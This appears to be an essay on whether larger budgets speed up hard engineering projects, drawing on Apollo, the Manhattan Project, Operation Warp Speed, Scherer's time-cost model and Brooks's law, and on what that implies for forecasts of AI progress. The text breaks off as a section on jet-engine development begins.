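# When More Money Speeds Up Hard Engineering, and What That Implies for AI Forecasts

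## What it means for money to speed up technical work

Apollo astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969, a little over eight years after President Kennedy asked whether the United States could get there before the Soviet Union. The US programme to build a nuclear-powered aircraft spent about $1 billion over 15 years, and no aircraft ever flew on nuclear power.

Both were large public efforts at the edge of what engineers then knew. Apollo cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, and involved about 400,000 people, according to Fox Business' *The Apollo 11 Moon landing cost billions of dollars* (2019). GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, put the cost of the aircraft at $1.04 billion and noted that the programme had not built a prototype when it ended in 1961. Apollo cost about 25 times as much, so the comparison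 alone cannot show that more money would have failed to produce the aircraft.

Money speeds up technical work when a larger budget brings a result earlier than a smaller one would have. Whether money has this effect matters for AI forecasts because AI capability and spending on computing power have grown together for years. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) note that it is unclear whether computing power can keep growing at its recent rate through 2030.

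### From a budget to something useful

Several steps lie between a budget and a useful result. Managers use the money to hire people and buy equipment. Those people make attempts, such as designs, experiments, test flights, or training runs for an AI model. Some attempts improve technical performance, for example thrust or reliability. Higher performance is valuable if somebody has a use for it. Any of these steps can fail even if the others succeed.

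Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of methods for measuring the returns to research, warn that doubling a research budget does not necessarily double the real research input. A large buyer pushes up the prices of what it buys, and the next researcher hired may be less productive than the average one already employed.

People and equipment may then stand idle. In December 1952 General Electric, a contractor on the nuclear aircraft, had trained staff ready for a set of reactor experiments, but the company and the Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for the reactor, had not agreed on an indemnity clause. GAO concluded that this may have delayed the work. It also counted about $17.1 million of facilities that the programme never used for their intended purpose, or used very little, because its aims kept changing. Performance still fell short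 when engineers did make their attempts. They ran turbojet engines on nuclear heat, but only on the ground.

A technology's performance can also improve without making it useful. During one change of direction, the Atomic Energy Commission told the Department of Defense that it would be "deplorable" to develop a reactor capable of sustained flight and then discover that the military had no requirement for it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in AI. Systems might become much better at the narrow task of improving AI algorithms without becoming much better at the broad range of work that has economic value. The paper cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the same executives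 expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, so the survey is as consistent with delayed economic benefits as with none.

### Four cases that look alike

When a large budget produces little, people often say that money does not help. That can mean at least four things, which are easier to tell apart with an invented example. A firm makes an industrial valve that sticks once in every ten openings, and pays engineers to make it more reliable.

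Under **diminishing returns**, each extra dollar helps, but less than the one before it. The firm's first five engineers fix the obvious faults. The next five partly repeat one another's experiments, so ten engineers get less than twice as far as five. Economists call this overlap "stepping on toes", and Erdil and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of earlier estimates that found it fairly strong.

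Under **negative returns**, more money delays the work. Suppose the firm hires twenty newcomers a month before a deadline, and its experienced engineers stop design work to train them. The valve is then ready later than it would have been without the new staff.

A **ceiling** is a level of performance that no amount of spending can exceed. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, a small program that carries out a core calculation on a chip. If a kernel already runs at 50% efficiency, further work can at most double its efficiency. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may still be far from their ceilings.

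The last case is **a gain that is possible but not worth its price**. The firm could halve the failures by machining the valve from a metal that costs ten times as much, but its customers would refuse to pay for it. The engineering works, and the price may stop being an obstacle if the metal becomes cheaper or a customer with a greater need turns up.

A technology approaching a ceiling shows smaller and smaller gains per dollar, as it would under ordinary diminishing returns, so a curve fitted to past results may not distinguish the two. Better evidence for a ceiling usually comes from knowing why it exists. A chip, for example, cannot do more work than it was built to handle. Under diminishing returns, a government or company that wants the result badly enough can still buy it, but at a ceiling it has to change the method or the goal.

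### The choice of yardstick

Whether progress seems to be slowing depends partly on the scale. Suppose the firm cuts the valve's failure rate by 90% each year, and that failures are independent.

| Year | Openings that succeed | Average openings per failure | Chance of 1,000 openings without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10 | practically zero |
| 2 | 99% | 100 | about 0.004% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1,000 | about 37% |
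| 4 | 99.99% | 10,000 | about 90% |

An analyst who plots the valve's success rate sees gains of 9 points, then 0.9, then 0.09, and may conclude that progress has almost stopped. Plotted as openings per failure, the same record shows exponential growth with no sign of slowing. For a customer whose process needs 1,000 faultless openings in a row, the valve was useless for two years and then quickly became worth buying. All three descriptions are correct, but the customer's is the best guide to the valve's value because it is closest to how the valve is used.

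AI progress can also look steady or explosive depending on the scale used to measure it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. On that scale, the best models improved along a roughly straight line, by about 0.55 points a year. The paper then relates the scale to the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The fit is close though imperfect, and in the fitted formula each gain of 0.55 points multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6. The formula gives GPT-4, at 1.60 points, a time horizon of just under 4 minutes, and GPT-5, at 2.65 points, a time horizon of about 3 hours.

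Equal multiples also do not always represent equal achievements. METR, the research non-profit that publishes the best-known time horizons, assumes in its estimates that a task's difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time a person needs, so every tenfold increase in time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and fitted a flexible curve to METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. Their estimates predicted held-out results better overall. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes and was close to METR's straight line elsewhere, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Their finding concerns how much harder the tasks became as time horizons grew, and they do not dispute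 that this growth was exponential.

### The research equation

Economists often describe the link between effort and progress with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Whitfill and colleagues apply it to AI in essentially this form:

dA/dt = c · A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is the level of a technology on some scale, E is the research effort per year, c is a constant, and dA/dt is the rate at which A rises. The progress made in a year depends on that year's effort and on how far the technology has already come.

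The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much the rate of progress responds to more effort at one time. It is an elasticity, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the percentage change in an output caused by a one-percent change in an input, with the other inputs held fixed. With λ = 0.5, doubling the yearly effort multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.5, or about 1.41, and doubling the rate takes four times the effort. With λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate, and with λ = 0, more effort makes no difference.

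The exponent β (beta) gives the effect of past progress. It is easier to read after dividing both sides by A, which turns the rate of progress into a percentage growth rate:

(1/A) · dA/dt = c · E^λ · A^(−β)

If β = 0, constant effort produces the same percentage improvement every year. If β = 1, constant effort produces the same absolute improvement every year, so the percentage growth rate has halved by the time the technology has doubled. With λ = 0.5, restoring the original rate then takes four times the original effort. A negative β would mean that past progress makes further progress easier, so growth accelerates even with constant effort. Cunningham and colleagues report that evidence from traditional industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, points firmly to a positive β, because steady growth has required ever more research.

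The equation's results also depend on how progress is measured. Erdil and colleagues recommend it for measures on which exponentially growing effort should eventually produce exponential growth, but they admit that it may be unclear whether to use a given data series, its logarithm or its exponential. For the valve, openings per failure might qualify, but the success rate would not because it can't exceed 100%.

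With fixed, positive values of λ and β, the equation covers only one of the four cases, diminishing returns. It has no ceiling, because constant effort keeps raising A forever, however slowly. In the equation, more effort also never slows the work, and price and usefulness don't appear. A forecaster who relies on it therefore has to account for the other three cases separately.

Measuring the two exponents separately is difficult. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues assumed λ = 1 and estimated β at 3.1 for the economy as a whole between 1930 and 2015. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites that estimate but uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. The ratio of λ to β, which governs long-run growth, is nearly the same in both pairs, at 0.32 and 0.31. But if effort doubled tomorrow, the rate of progress would double under the first pair and rise by 68% under the second. For many individual technologies,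 the data are even poorer. Erdil and colleagues found that often no available measure of effort explains progress significantly better than assuming effort has no effect, so forecasters have to rely heavily on prior judgement.

### A faster project and an improving technology

People arguing about money and progress often treat two questions as one: whether spending faster finishes a given project sooner, and whether ever-higher spending keeps a whole technology improving.

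A project's critical path, the longest chain of steps that people must do one after another, sets its shortest possible duration. Suppose the valve firm needs two months to design a new model, three to cast it and six to test it, while a writer spends four months on the manual. The critical path is eleven months long. Hiring a second writer would not bring the launch forward, because the manual is not on that path. A second test rig would bring it forward if the test consists of counting openings and the firm can split the count between two valves, but it would save no time if the test is meant to show what six months of corrosion does to the metal.

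The timing of funding matters too. Spending on Apollo peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing, and The Planetary Society credits the programme's success partly to having "the money it needed when it needed it". Artemis, NASA's current programme to return astronauts to the Moon, has been funded more slowly. *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026) puts Apollo's cost through its first landing at about $290 billion in 2025 dollars, against a projected total of about $105 billion for Artemis, counted from 2017. By March 2026, Artemis had been running for about as long as Apollo took to reach its first landing, but had not yet landed anyone. This fits the view that faster spending speeds up the work, but it is weak evidence on its own because the two programmes also differ in technology and politics.

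A whole technology has no final step to reach, and whether money speeds up its progress depends on whether research effort can grow quickly enough to offset the rising difficulty. Apollo gives little guidance here because its spending proved unsustainable, in The Planetary Society's judgement, and nobody learned what another decade at the 1966 level would have bought. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can speed up in calendar time even when each further improvement requires more work, provided that enough additional people work in parallel and share methods and results. Output per researcher then falls while total output per year rises, but only for as long as the effort keeps growing.

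## Crash programmes: paying for many approaches at once

Engineers facing a new problem often have several possible solutions and no way of knowing which will work. They can try the solutions one after another or pay to try many at the same time. A crash programme, which spends much more money to finish sooner, often tries many at once. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, worked out how much the extra speed costs.

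### Scherer's model

Suppose engineers can list N approaches to a problem. In the simplest version of the model, every approach has the same chance of success, p, costs the same amount, M, and takes one period, say a year. The approaches succeed or fail independently of one another, and a single success solves the problem. All N fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

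1 − (1 − p)^N

Scherer considers ten approaches, each with a 20% chance of success. The chance that all ten fail is 0.8^10, or about 0.11, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.89, whether the engineers try them together or in turn. If they start all ten at once, they spend 10M and know the result after one period. If they try them in turn, they stop at the first success or after the tenth failure. They always pay 1M for the first approach, pay for the second only if the first fails (a chance of 0.8), pay for the third only if the first two fail (0.64), and so on. Adding the ten terms gives an expected cost of 4.46M. Each attempt takes one period, so the expected duration is 4.46 periods.

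The same arithmetic covers the schedules in between:

| Approaches run together | Expected duration, in periods | Expected cost | Extra cost per period saved, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.46 | 4.46M | – |
| 2 | 2.48 | 4.96M | 0.25M |
| 5 | 1.33 | 6.64M | 1.5M |
| 10 | 1.00 | 10M | 10M |

This is a convex time-cost curve, meaning that each further saving of time costs more than the last. Running two approaches at a time instead of one cuts the expected wait by almost half and adds 11% to the cost. Running ten instead of five saves a third of a period and adds 51% to the cost. The first five have a 67% chance of including a success, so two times in three, engineers who start all ten together pay for five they didn't need.

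Haste costs more when the sponsor demands more certainty. Scherer compared the cost of running every approach in one period with the cost of spreading them evenly over 25 periods. The fast schedule cost about 1.4 times as much as the slow one for a 50% chance of overall success, 2.0 times as much for 80%, 3.0 times for 95% and 4.3 times for 99%. More certainty requires a longer list of approaches. If each has a 5% chance of working, it takes 14 to reach a 50% chance of success, 59 to reach 95% and 90 to reach 99%. A sponsor who tries the 90 a few at a time can stop at the first success, which will probably come long before the end of the list, but running them all at once means paying for all 90.

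So far we have assumed that the engineers learn nothing from their failures. In practice, a failed attempt may show them which remaining approach looks best, or make the next attempt cheaper. Only a team that waits for the result of one attempt before starting the next can use these lessons, so the possibility of learning strengthens the case for the slow schedule. This may apply to cancer research. D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues suggest in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations* that it may still depend on discoveries that build on one another, in which case funding many rival cures at once would waste money. Despite its name, the US government's Cancer Moonshot spread a fairly modest $1.8 billion over seven years.

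Teams working in parallel may share ideas and equipment, and if several succeed, the sponsor can pick the best solution. Scherer doubted that sharing would usually outweigh the savings from waiting, partly because teams inside one organisation tend to pursue the approach its leaders favour. His example was the US Air Force's early attachment to heat sinks, blocks of material that absorb the heat of a warhead's re-entry.

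Whether speed is worth paying for depends on the cost of delay. Suppose a solution brings in a steady benefit each period from when it is found until a fixed date far in the future. Ignoring interest, the best of the four schedules in the table is to try the ten approaches one at a time if the benefit is below about 0.34M per period, two at a time up to about 2M, five at a time up to about 15M, and all ten together above that. If the benefit lasts longer, success is worth more in total, which justifies adding less promising approaches to the list. In Scherer's simulations, the number of approaches started per period strongly affected a project's net value. The planned length of the project mattered much less, because work scheduled for later years might never be necessary.

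### When approaches fail together

If the approaches are independent, the formula implies that a sponsor with enough money can make success nearly certain. With twenty approaches that each have a 20% chance, at least one would succeed 99% of the time. But if there is a 30% chance that no known approach can work, perhaps because all of them rely on a physical effect that is weaker than engineers believe, adding approaches cannot raise the chance of success above 70%. If each approach still has a 20% chance overall, ten of them give a 68% chance of success and twenty give 70%. Doubling the budget to fund twenty instead of ten adds about two percentage points, compared with almost ten if the approaches were independent.

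D'Souza and colleagues give a real example, using estimates by Athey and colleagues for 20 COVID-19 vaccine candidates. The four most promising each had a 28.8% chance of success. If their failures were independent, there would be a 74.3% chance that at least one succeeded. But three of the four used inactivated virus, a method that might not have worked against COVID-19 at all. Allowing for shared causes of failure reduced the chance to 63.1%.

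Replacing one of those three with a candidate based on messenger RNA (mRNA), which instructs the body's own cells to make a viral protein, raised it to 65.8%. The mRNA candidate had only a 21.6% chance of success on its own, because nobody had yet licensed such a vaccine, but it was less likely to fail at the same time as the others. Returns diminished steeply even with a well-chosen list. The best three candidates gave a 58% chance of at least one success, and all twenty gave 87%.

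A sponsor deciding whether to pay for more approaches needs to know how different they are, because ten versions of one idea may offer little more protection against failure than two or three.

### The atomic bomb and the COVID-19 vaccines

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, followed the logic that Scherer set out two decades later. President Roosevelt gave tentative approval in January 1942, and a test bomb exploded in July 1945. At the start nobody knew which way of making bomb material would work on an industrial scale, so the project's managers paid for several. They produced enriched uranium in Tennessee and plutonium in Washington State. They built large plants for three uranium enrichment methods before they had finished testing the methods. Gross and Sampat (2021), in *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy*, treat such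 duplication as insurance, which is worth buying in a crisis because spending too little can do far more harm than spending too much.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at $2.2 billion, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars. The original estimate was about $148 million, a fifteenth as much. In the simple model, engineers know what each approach will cost before they start it, but the project's managers did not. They could carry on because the sponsor cared far more about time than money. In February 1944, leaders in Congress gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding without knowing what it was for. The duplication also gave the United States two kinds of bomb, the uranium bomb used at Hiroshima and the plutonium bomb used at Nagasaki.

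Operation Warp Speed, which the US government launched in May 2020, deliberately imitated earlier crash programmes. It aimed for 300 million doses of a safe and effective COVID-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. It backed six candidates, two from each of three technologies. It also paid companies to build production capacity "at risk", before regulators had decided whether to approve the vaccines, so that manufacturing would not have to wait for trial results. Two candidates, from Pfizer and Moderna, completed trials in ten months, and vaccinations began in December 2020. Developing a vaccine usually takes ten years or more. Most accounts put the budget at $18 billion, though some officials have suggested $26 billion to $30 billion.

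Even the higher figure was small compared with the cost of delay. An early forecast of the pandemic's harm to the United States came to $26 billion a day. D'Souza and colleagues cite an estimate that building capacity early reduced American losses by $390 billion if it brought the vaccines forward by three months. Vaccine companies normally wait for approval before building factories because few problems offer benefits on that scale.

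How a government pays can also change the cost of running many approaches. D'Souza and colleagues imagine two vaccine candidates that each cost $1 billion to develop, one with a 50% chance of success and the other with a 10% chance. A prize would have to be $10 billion to attract the second firm, and offering it to both firms would bring the expected payout to $6 billion. Funding both firms' development directly would cost $2 billion, but the government would then pay for failed attempts too, and firms may overstate their costs. Warp Speed combined direct funding with advance orders for doses.

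Four of the six candidates eventually won US approval. Historically, fewer than 7% of vaccine candidates sponsored outside industry have reached the market. At that rate, there would have been at most a 35% chance that even one of six independent candidates would succeed. These six evidently had better odds, probably because much of the science was already in place. Researchers had spent the previous decade studying coronaviruses, developing ways to deliver mRNA and working out how to stabilise the proteins that vaccines use.

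Money was not the only reason for the speed, either. Pfizer turned down government funding for its research and accepted only an advance order. Regulators also changed their procedures, in one case turning a letter into formal guidance in two weeks instead of the typical year. Money did not remove every obstacle to production. By the end of January 2021, the United States had received 63 million doses, and supply problems and shortages of skilled workers had delayed the rest.

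### The crash programme that Apollo turned down

Apollo's managers did not think of it as a crash programme, although it is often cited as the classic example. In 1962 President Kennedy asked whether the first landing could take place in late 1966, a year earlier than planned. NASA's administrator, James Webb, replied in October that the existing plan was "a vigorous and driving effort" but not a crash programme, and that a landing in 1966 would require one (NASA, 1962).

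The following month, the Bureau of the Budget's *Memorandum for the President* gave Kennedy four possible schedules, with the money Congress would have to provide each year. Together they amount to a time-cost curve that officials drew up in advance, which is rare. The figures are in billions of dollars.

| Target for first landing | 1963 | 1964 | 1965 | 1966 | 1967 | Total, 1963–67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
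| Late 1966 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 16.9 |
| Mid-1967 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 15.1 |
| Late 1967 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 15.1 |
| Late 1968 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 14.7 |

The total for late 1968 omits whatever NASA would have spent after 1967, so it understates the cost of going slowly. The other three rows have the convex shape that Scherer's model predicts. Moving the target from late to mid-1967 would have added nothing to the total, although NASA would have needed $400 million sooner. Moving it forward again to late 1966 would have added $1.8 billion. NASA expected the crash schedule to cost 10–15% more in 1965–67 alone, which implies a larger difference. The extra money would have paid for overtime, double and triple shifts, and parallel work on alternative components in case the first choice failed. Webb warned that even with this money, the schedule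 would leave no room for a serious test failure.

Kennedy pressed the point at a meeting on 21 November, asking Webb whether an extra $440 million would save six months (John F. Kennedy Library, *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*). Webb doubted that it would bring the landing forward at all. Robert Seamans, another senior NASA official, said that a crash programme that ran into trouble could take longer to put right than a better-paced one, which would mean negative returns. Brainerd Holmes, who ran NASA's crewed programme, was more favourable to spending and said that lack of money was already holding back work NASA should have been doing.

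The contractors also wanted to spend more. Boeing offered to put 7,000 people on the first stage of the Saturn V, the rocket that would carry astronauts to the Moon, when NASA had planned for 3,900. Webb thought that around 4,000 would do the job better. Both sides had interests of their own, since aerospace companies had spare engineers to keep employed and Webb worried about runaway costs and the programme's standing in Congress. Kennedy's advisers favoured the late-1967 target, and nobody found out whether the extra money would have sped up the work.

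Apollo was still enormous, with its own budget peaking at $3.0 billion in fiscal 1966, or 2.2% of federal spending, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Service puts the total cost at $19.4 billion, less than The Planetary Society's $25.8 billion, and notes that analysts disagree about which activities to count. The $19.4 billion includes $6.4 billion for the Saturn V, $3.7 billion for the command and service modules and $2.2 billion for the lunar modules.

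### What money bought and what decisions saved

Apollo began from a strong technical base. Logsdon writes in *Planning for a Lunar Journey* that the plans Kennedy approved in 1961 rested on existing knowledge. NASA had proposed a lunar landing programme the year before. President Eisenhower asked for a study of its cost and reportedly said he would not "hock his jewels" to pay for it, according to an editorial note to NASA's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Man-in-Space* (1960). Work on the engine for the Saturn V's first stage was already under way.

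The basic physics of a trip to the Moon was not in doubt, but there were serious engineering and medical risks. When Kennedy announced the goal in May 1961, nobody had docked two spacecraft, and American astronauts had only 15 minutes of spaceflight experience. In late 1962, Holmes still thought that a week of weightlessness might affect the crew in ways that would force changes to the spacecraft.

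One of the largest choices was how to make the trip. A single large craft could fly directly to the lunar surface and back, but that would require an even bigger rocket than the Saturn V. Astronauts could instead join parts of a craft in Earth orbit, or leave the main craft in lunar orbit and descend in a small lander. NASA chose the lander approach, called lunar-orbit rendezvous. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had strong reservations but eventually accepted that, given where the programme stood, it offered the best chance of an early landing.

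The Manhattan Project's managers had faced a similar choice and built plants for several methods. NASA kept studying a direct flight by two astronauts, but committed its main effort to one plan. It could rely on one plan because the options differed mainly in cost, risk and schedule, which engineers could compare on paper. *Chariots for Apollo* reports that Lester Lees, a critic of the lunar-orbit plan, agreed that all four options under discussion were technically feasible. Choosing early saved NASA from paying for several complete Moon programmes, but a hidden flaw in the chosen plan would have caused a long delay.

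A later decision shortened testing. In 1962, according to NASA, the schedule called for six Saturn V launches without a crew. In 1963 George Mueller, who had replaced Holmes, adopted "all-up" testing, in which the first launch would carry every stage in working order instead of testing them one at a time. The first Saturn V flew in November 1967, and the third carried astronauts around the Moon in December 1968. NASA launched a Saturn V every two or three months in the first half of 1969. Even at that pace, the other four uncrewed flights in the 1962 schedule would have added eight to ten months and pushed the landing into 1970.

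The programme also had a failure that its crash schedule left no time for. In January 1967 a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. NASA rebuilt much of the crew cabin, replacing its hatch and flammable materials, and flew no astronauts for the next 21 months. The Moon landing took place in July 1969, about 21 months later than the 1962 plan had scheduled. The fire cannot explain the whole delay, because the rocket's first flight was also 19 months behind that plan.

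Money was decisive in starting the work. Eisenhower had a plan but would not fund it. Kennedy did, and NASA's total funding doubled from $1.8 billion in fiscal 1962 to $3.7 billion in 1963. The Budget Bureau's late-1968 option suggests that a $900 million cut in 1964 would have delayed the target by about a year. There is a much weaker case that even more money would have produced an earlier landing. Most of NASA's leaders doubted it at the time, and two of the largest time savings came from choosing one route to the Moon and flying fewer tests.

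Economists Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley reach a compatible view from different evidence. In the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor says that the space race sped up the development of existing ideas without necessarily adding new knowledge. Space-related industries in places with suitable expertise grew by 35–50%, but Kantor and Whalley found little sign that these industries became more productive or that neighbouring industries benefited. Each dollar of spending raised output by about 30 cents. Industrial productivity measures what engineers learned only indirectly, so the result does not prove that they learned little from Apollo.

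Vaccine history fits the same pattern. A commission in the Second World War produced the first licensed American flu vaccine in under two years, building on research from the 1930s. Crash programmes against anthrax and some other germs failed in the same decade because scientists understood those germs less well. D'Souza and colleagues conclude that crash programmes can pull together and apply new science but rarely generate it.

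### Why energy research went differently

After the oil shock of 1973, the United States greatly increased its spending on energy research. President Carter called the effort "the moral equivalent of war". Between 1975 and 1980, government spending on energy technology averaged $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars, which matched Apollo's average. By 2008 the total had reached $118 billion, just short of the $120 billion that Apollo and the Manhattan Project had cost together. Yet observers generally regard the energy programmes as less successful than those two projects.

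The Congressional Research Service attributes much of the difference to the programmes' goals. Apollo and the Manhattan Project each had one goal, and anyone could tell when they had reached it. Energy research aimed for a wider range of fuels and technologies, commercial success and less environmental damage, and these goals sometimes conflicted. For example, a new fuel could be cheap enough to sell but pollute too much.

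The customer was different too. The government wanted the bomb and the Moon landing for itself, and neither had to compete with a cheaper product. A new energy technology had to appeal to private companies and households, who could keep buying oil instead. In 1980 Congress set up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to support large projects that industry considered too risky. It closed in 1986. The reasons included falling energy prices, environmental problems, administrative difficulties and a lack of support from the Reagan administration. Its engineers could have met every technical target and still produced fuel that cost too much to sell.

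The comparison has weaknesses. Energy research matched Apollo's yearly spending for only six years, and at its peak it took 0.1% of national income, against 0.4% for each of the other two. Its task was arguably also larger, since changing a country's energy supply means replacing equipment in millions of buildings and vehicles. Success is also harder to recognise when the goal is vague, because gradual improvement in power stations or insulation has no equivalent of Apollo's landing date.

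A programme with a single customer and a clear end point can still fail. The Soviet Moon programme had both, but its giant N1 rocket failed on all four launches between 1969 and 1972.

That failure is much less famous than Apollo. If people remember the successes and forget the failures, judging by well-known cases will make crash programmes look more reliable than they are. Gross and Sampat, whose main case is the successful American research effort of the Second World War, leave open whether there are examples of failed crisis programmes. To find past missions to compare, D'Souza and colleagues asked an AI chatbot for important government projects with a tangible goal and a deadline, and kept those that had cost over $1 billion in 2023 dollars. Their list of seven innovation missions includes one clear disappointment, the Strategic Defense Initiative, which spent $63 billion on space-based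 missile defences that the United States never deployed. The list omits the nuclear-powered aircraft, which cost enough to qualify.

A fair estimate of how often crash programmes succeed would need a list of programmes drawn up before anyone knew the results. Even then, single cases would prove little, because a sensible plan can still fail. In Scherer's example, a plan with ten independent approaches fails about one time in nine.

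## People, know-how and waiting time that money cannot buy quickly

Scherer's model assumes that a sponsor with enough money can start ten approaches at once. In practice, the sponsor has to find ten capable teams, and each attempt still takes a full period no matter how much is spent on it. Limits like these can delay a project even when it has plenty of money and sound science.

### Coordination

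Fred Brooks, who had managed development of a large operating system at IBM, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". One reason is that newcomers need training, which delayed the valve firm when it hired people just before a deadline.

Suppose ten programmers have ten weeks of work left, or 100 person-weeks. Their manager adds five newcomers, who need four weeks of training. During those weeks, each newcomer produces nothing and takes up half of one experienced colleague's time. The team completes 30 person-weeks of work in the first four weeks instead of 40, then speeds up to 15 a week. It finishes after 8.7 weeks, about nine days early, but the project costs 130 person-weeks of pay instead of 100. With six weeks of work left, the same hiring would not have changed the finish date, and with four weeks left it would have made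 the project about five days late.

Communication is another reason. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk to each other. Ten people form 45 pairs and fifty people form 1,225, so a team five times as large has about 27 times as many pairs. The table assumes a 40-hour working week and half an hour of conversation per pair each week.

| People | Pairs | Hours a week left for other work, whole team |
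|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 355 |
| 20 | 190 | 610 |
| 40 | 780 | 820 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 775 |
| 60 | 1,770 | 630 |

Returns diminish up to about 40 people and are negative after that. Real organisations avoid this by dividing the work. Five teams of ten need only 235 links if their leaders handle all communication between teams: 45 inside each team and ten between the leaders. This helps only if each team can change its part without repeatedly breaking another's. Otherwise, members of different teams have to talk to each other anyway.

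Brooks called his law an "outrageous oversimplification". It applies to projects that are already late, and people added early have time to become useful. Hsia, Hsu and Kung (1999), in *Brooks' Law Revisited*, simulated software projects and found that adding people to a late one always raised its cost, but delayed it only when enough of the tasks had to be done in sequence.

Evidence from real projects is mixed. *How Much Is the Whole Really More than the Sum of Its Parts?* (Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi, 2014) found that open-source developers produced more per person in larger groups. *From Aristotle to Ringelmann* (Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer, 2016) studied 58 open-source projects with more than 30,000 developers and found the opposite. Output per person fell as teams grew, and it seemed to fall faster where more developers had to edit the same files. Even this result shows only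 diminishing returns, which is weaker than Brooks's claim. Neither study tested what happens when a manager adds staff to a late project.

### Scarce specialists

The number of experienced people in a field cannot grow much in a single year, even if the budget does. A larger budget may then raise pay, as Erdil and colleagues warned, without buying much more research.

Austan Goolsbee tested whether government research spending raises researchers' pay in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998). Most research spending goes on pay, so he compared changes in government research spending with the earnings of American scientists and engineers in a large household survey. Their pay rose significantly when the government spent more, especially in occupations close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates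 of what research funding achieves may be 30–50% too high, because they count higher pay as if it were more research. For example, a programme that seems to have paid for 140 extra researchers may have paid for only about 100.

Firms that receive no government money also have to match the higher salaries, so they can afford fewer researchers. Some of the extra research the government funds therefore replaces research these firms would otherwise have done.

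Higher pay does eventually draw more people into a field, but this can take years, as it did in US medical research. Congress roughly doubled the budget of the field's main funder, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), from $13.6 billion in 1998 to about $27 billion in 2003, and then let it level off. Universities had hired researchers and built laboratories during the increase, and those researchers needed grants of their own. Applications for research grants rose from about 24,000 in 1998 to about 46,000 in 2006. NIH funded around 30% of applications in 2003 but only about 20% in 2006.

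A student who started a doctorate in 1998 because of the new money would probably have finished around 2004, after the increase had ended. The money still let NIH pay for much more research than before. But the supply of researchers was still growing when the budget stopped growing, and a slower, longer increase would have matched it better.

A single company can get around the shortage by hiring from its rivals. Collins and Erickson (2011), in *A Chinese "Heart" for Large Civilian and Military Aircraft*, describe a state-owned Chinese engine developer that planned to expand its airliner-engine staff to 500 people by the end of 2011 and wanted 40% of the recruits to come from abroad. They took this as a sign that the company thought China had too few experienced engineers and that poaching would be quicker than training. Poaching can speed up one company's project, but it does little for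 the technology as a whole because the rival loses the engineer.

### Steps that must wait for one another

Money can shorten some of the steps on a project's critical path more than others. Suppose a development programme takes ten years, and 30% of that time goes on tests that engineers have to run one after another. If money speeds up everything else by a factor of k, the programme takes:

3 + 7/k years

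The total falls to 6.5 years if the other work goes twice as fast, 4.75 years at four times the pace, and 3.7 years at ten times. Unlimited money could remove at most 70% of the schedule, because the three years of testing would remain. Computer scientists call this calculation Amdahl's law, which limits how much a program gains from running on many processors.

The tests also take up a growing share of the schedule as the other work gets faster. When that work goes four times as fast, testing accounts for 63% of the schedule. Cutting a year from testing would then save about as much time as speeding up the other work from four times its original pace to ten times.

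Sometimes managers can shorten the serial part by changing the procedure, as NASA did when it flew all the stages of the Saturn V together. They can also split a test between several engines, but this has the same limit as it did for the valve firm. Ten engines can run for a total of 5,000 hours in three weeks, while one would need about seven months, and they may well reveal more manufacturing faults. But each engine will have run for only 500 hours, so none will show a crack that starts to grow after 3,000 hours.

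A failed test delays a project because engineers have to find the cause, change the design, build new parts and repeat the test. If a redesign and a repeat test take six months each, three failures add three years. Money can shorten the redesign by paying for more analysts and faster machining, but engineers still cannot find the next fault until the next test. AI developers face a different kind of wait, for chips and electrical power.

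### Why a jet engine is hard to develop

Developers of jet engines run into all of these limits. A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and lets the hot gas expand through a turbine, a set of bladed wheels that drives the compressor. The gas leaving the engine provides thrust.

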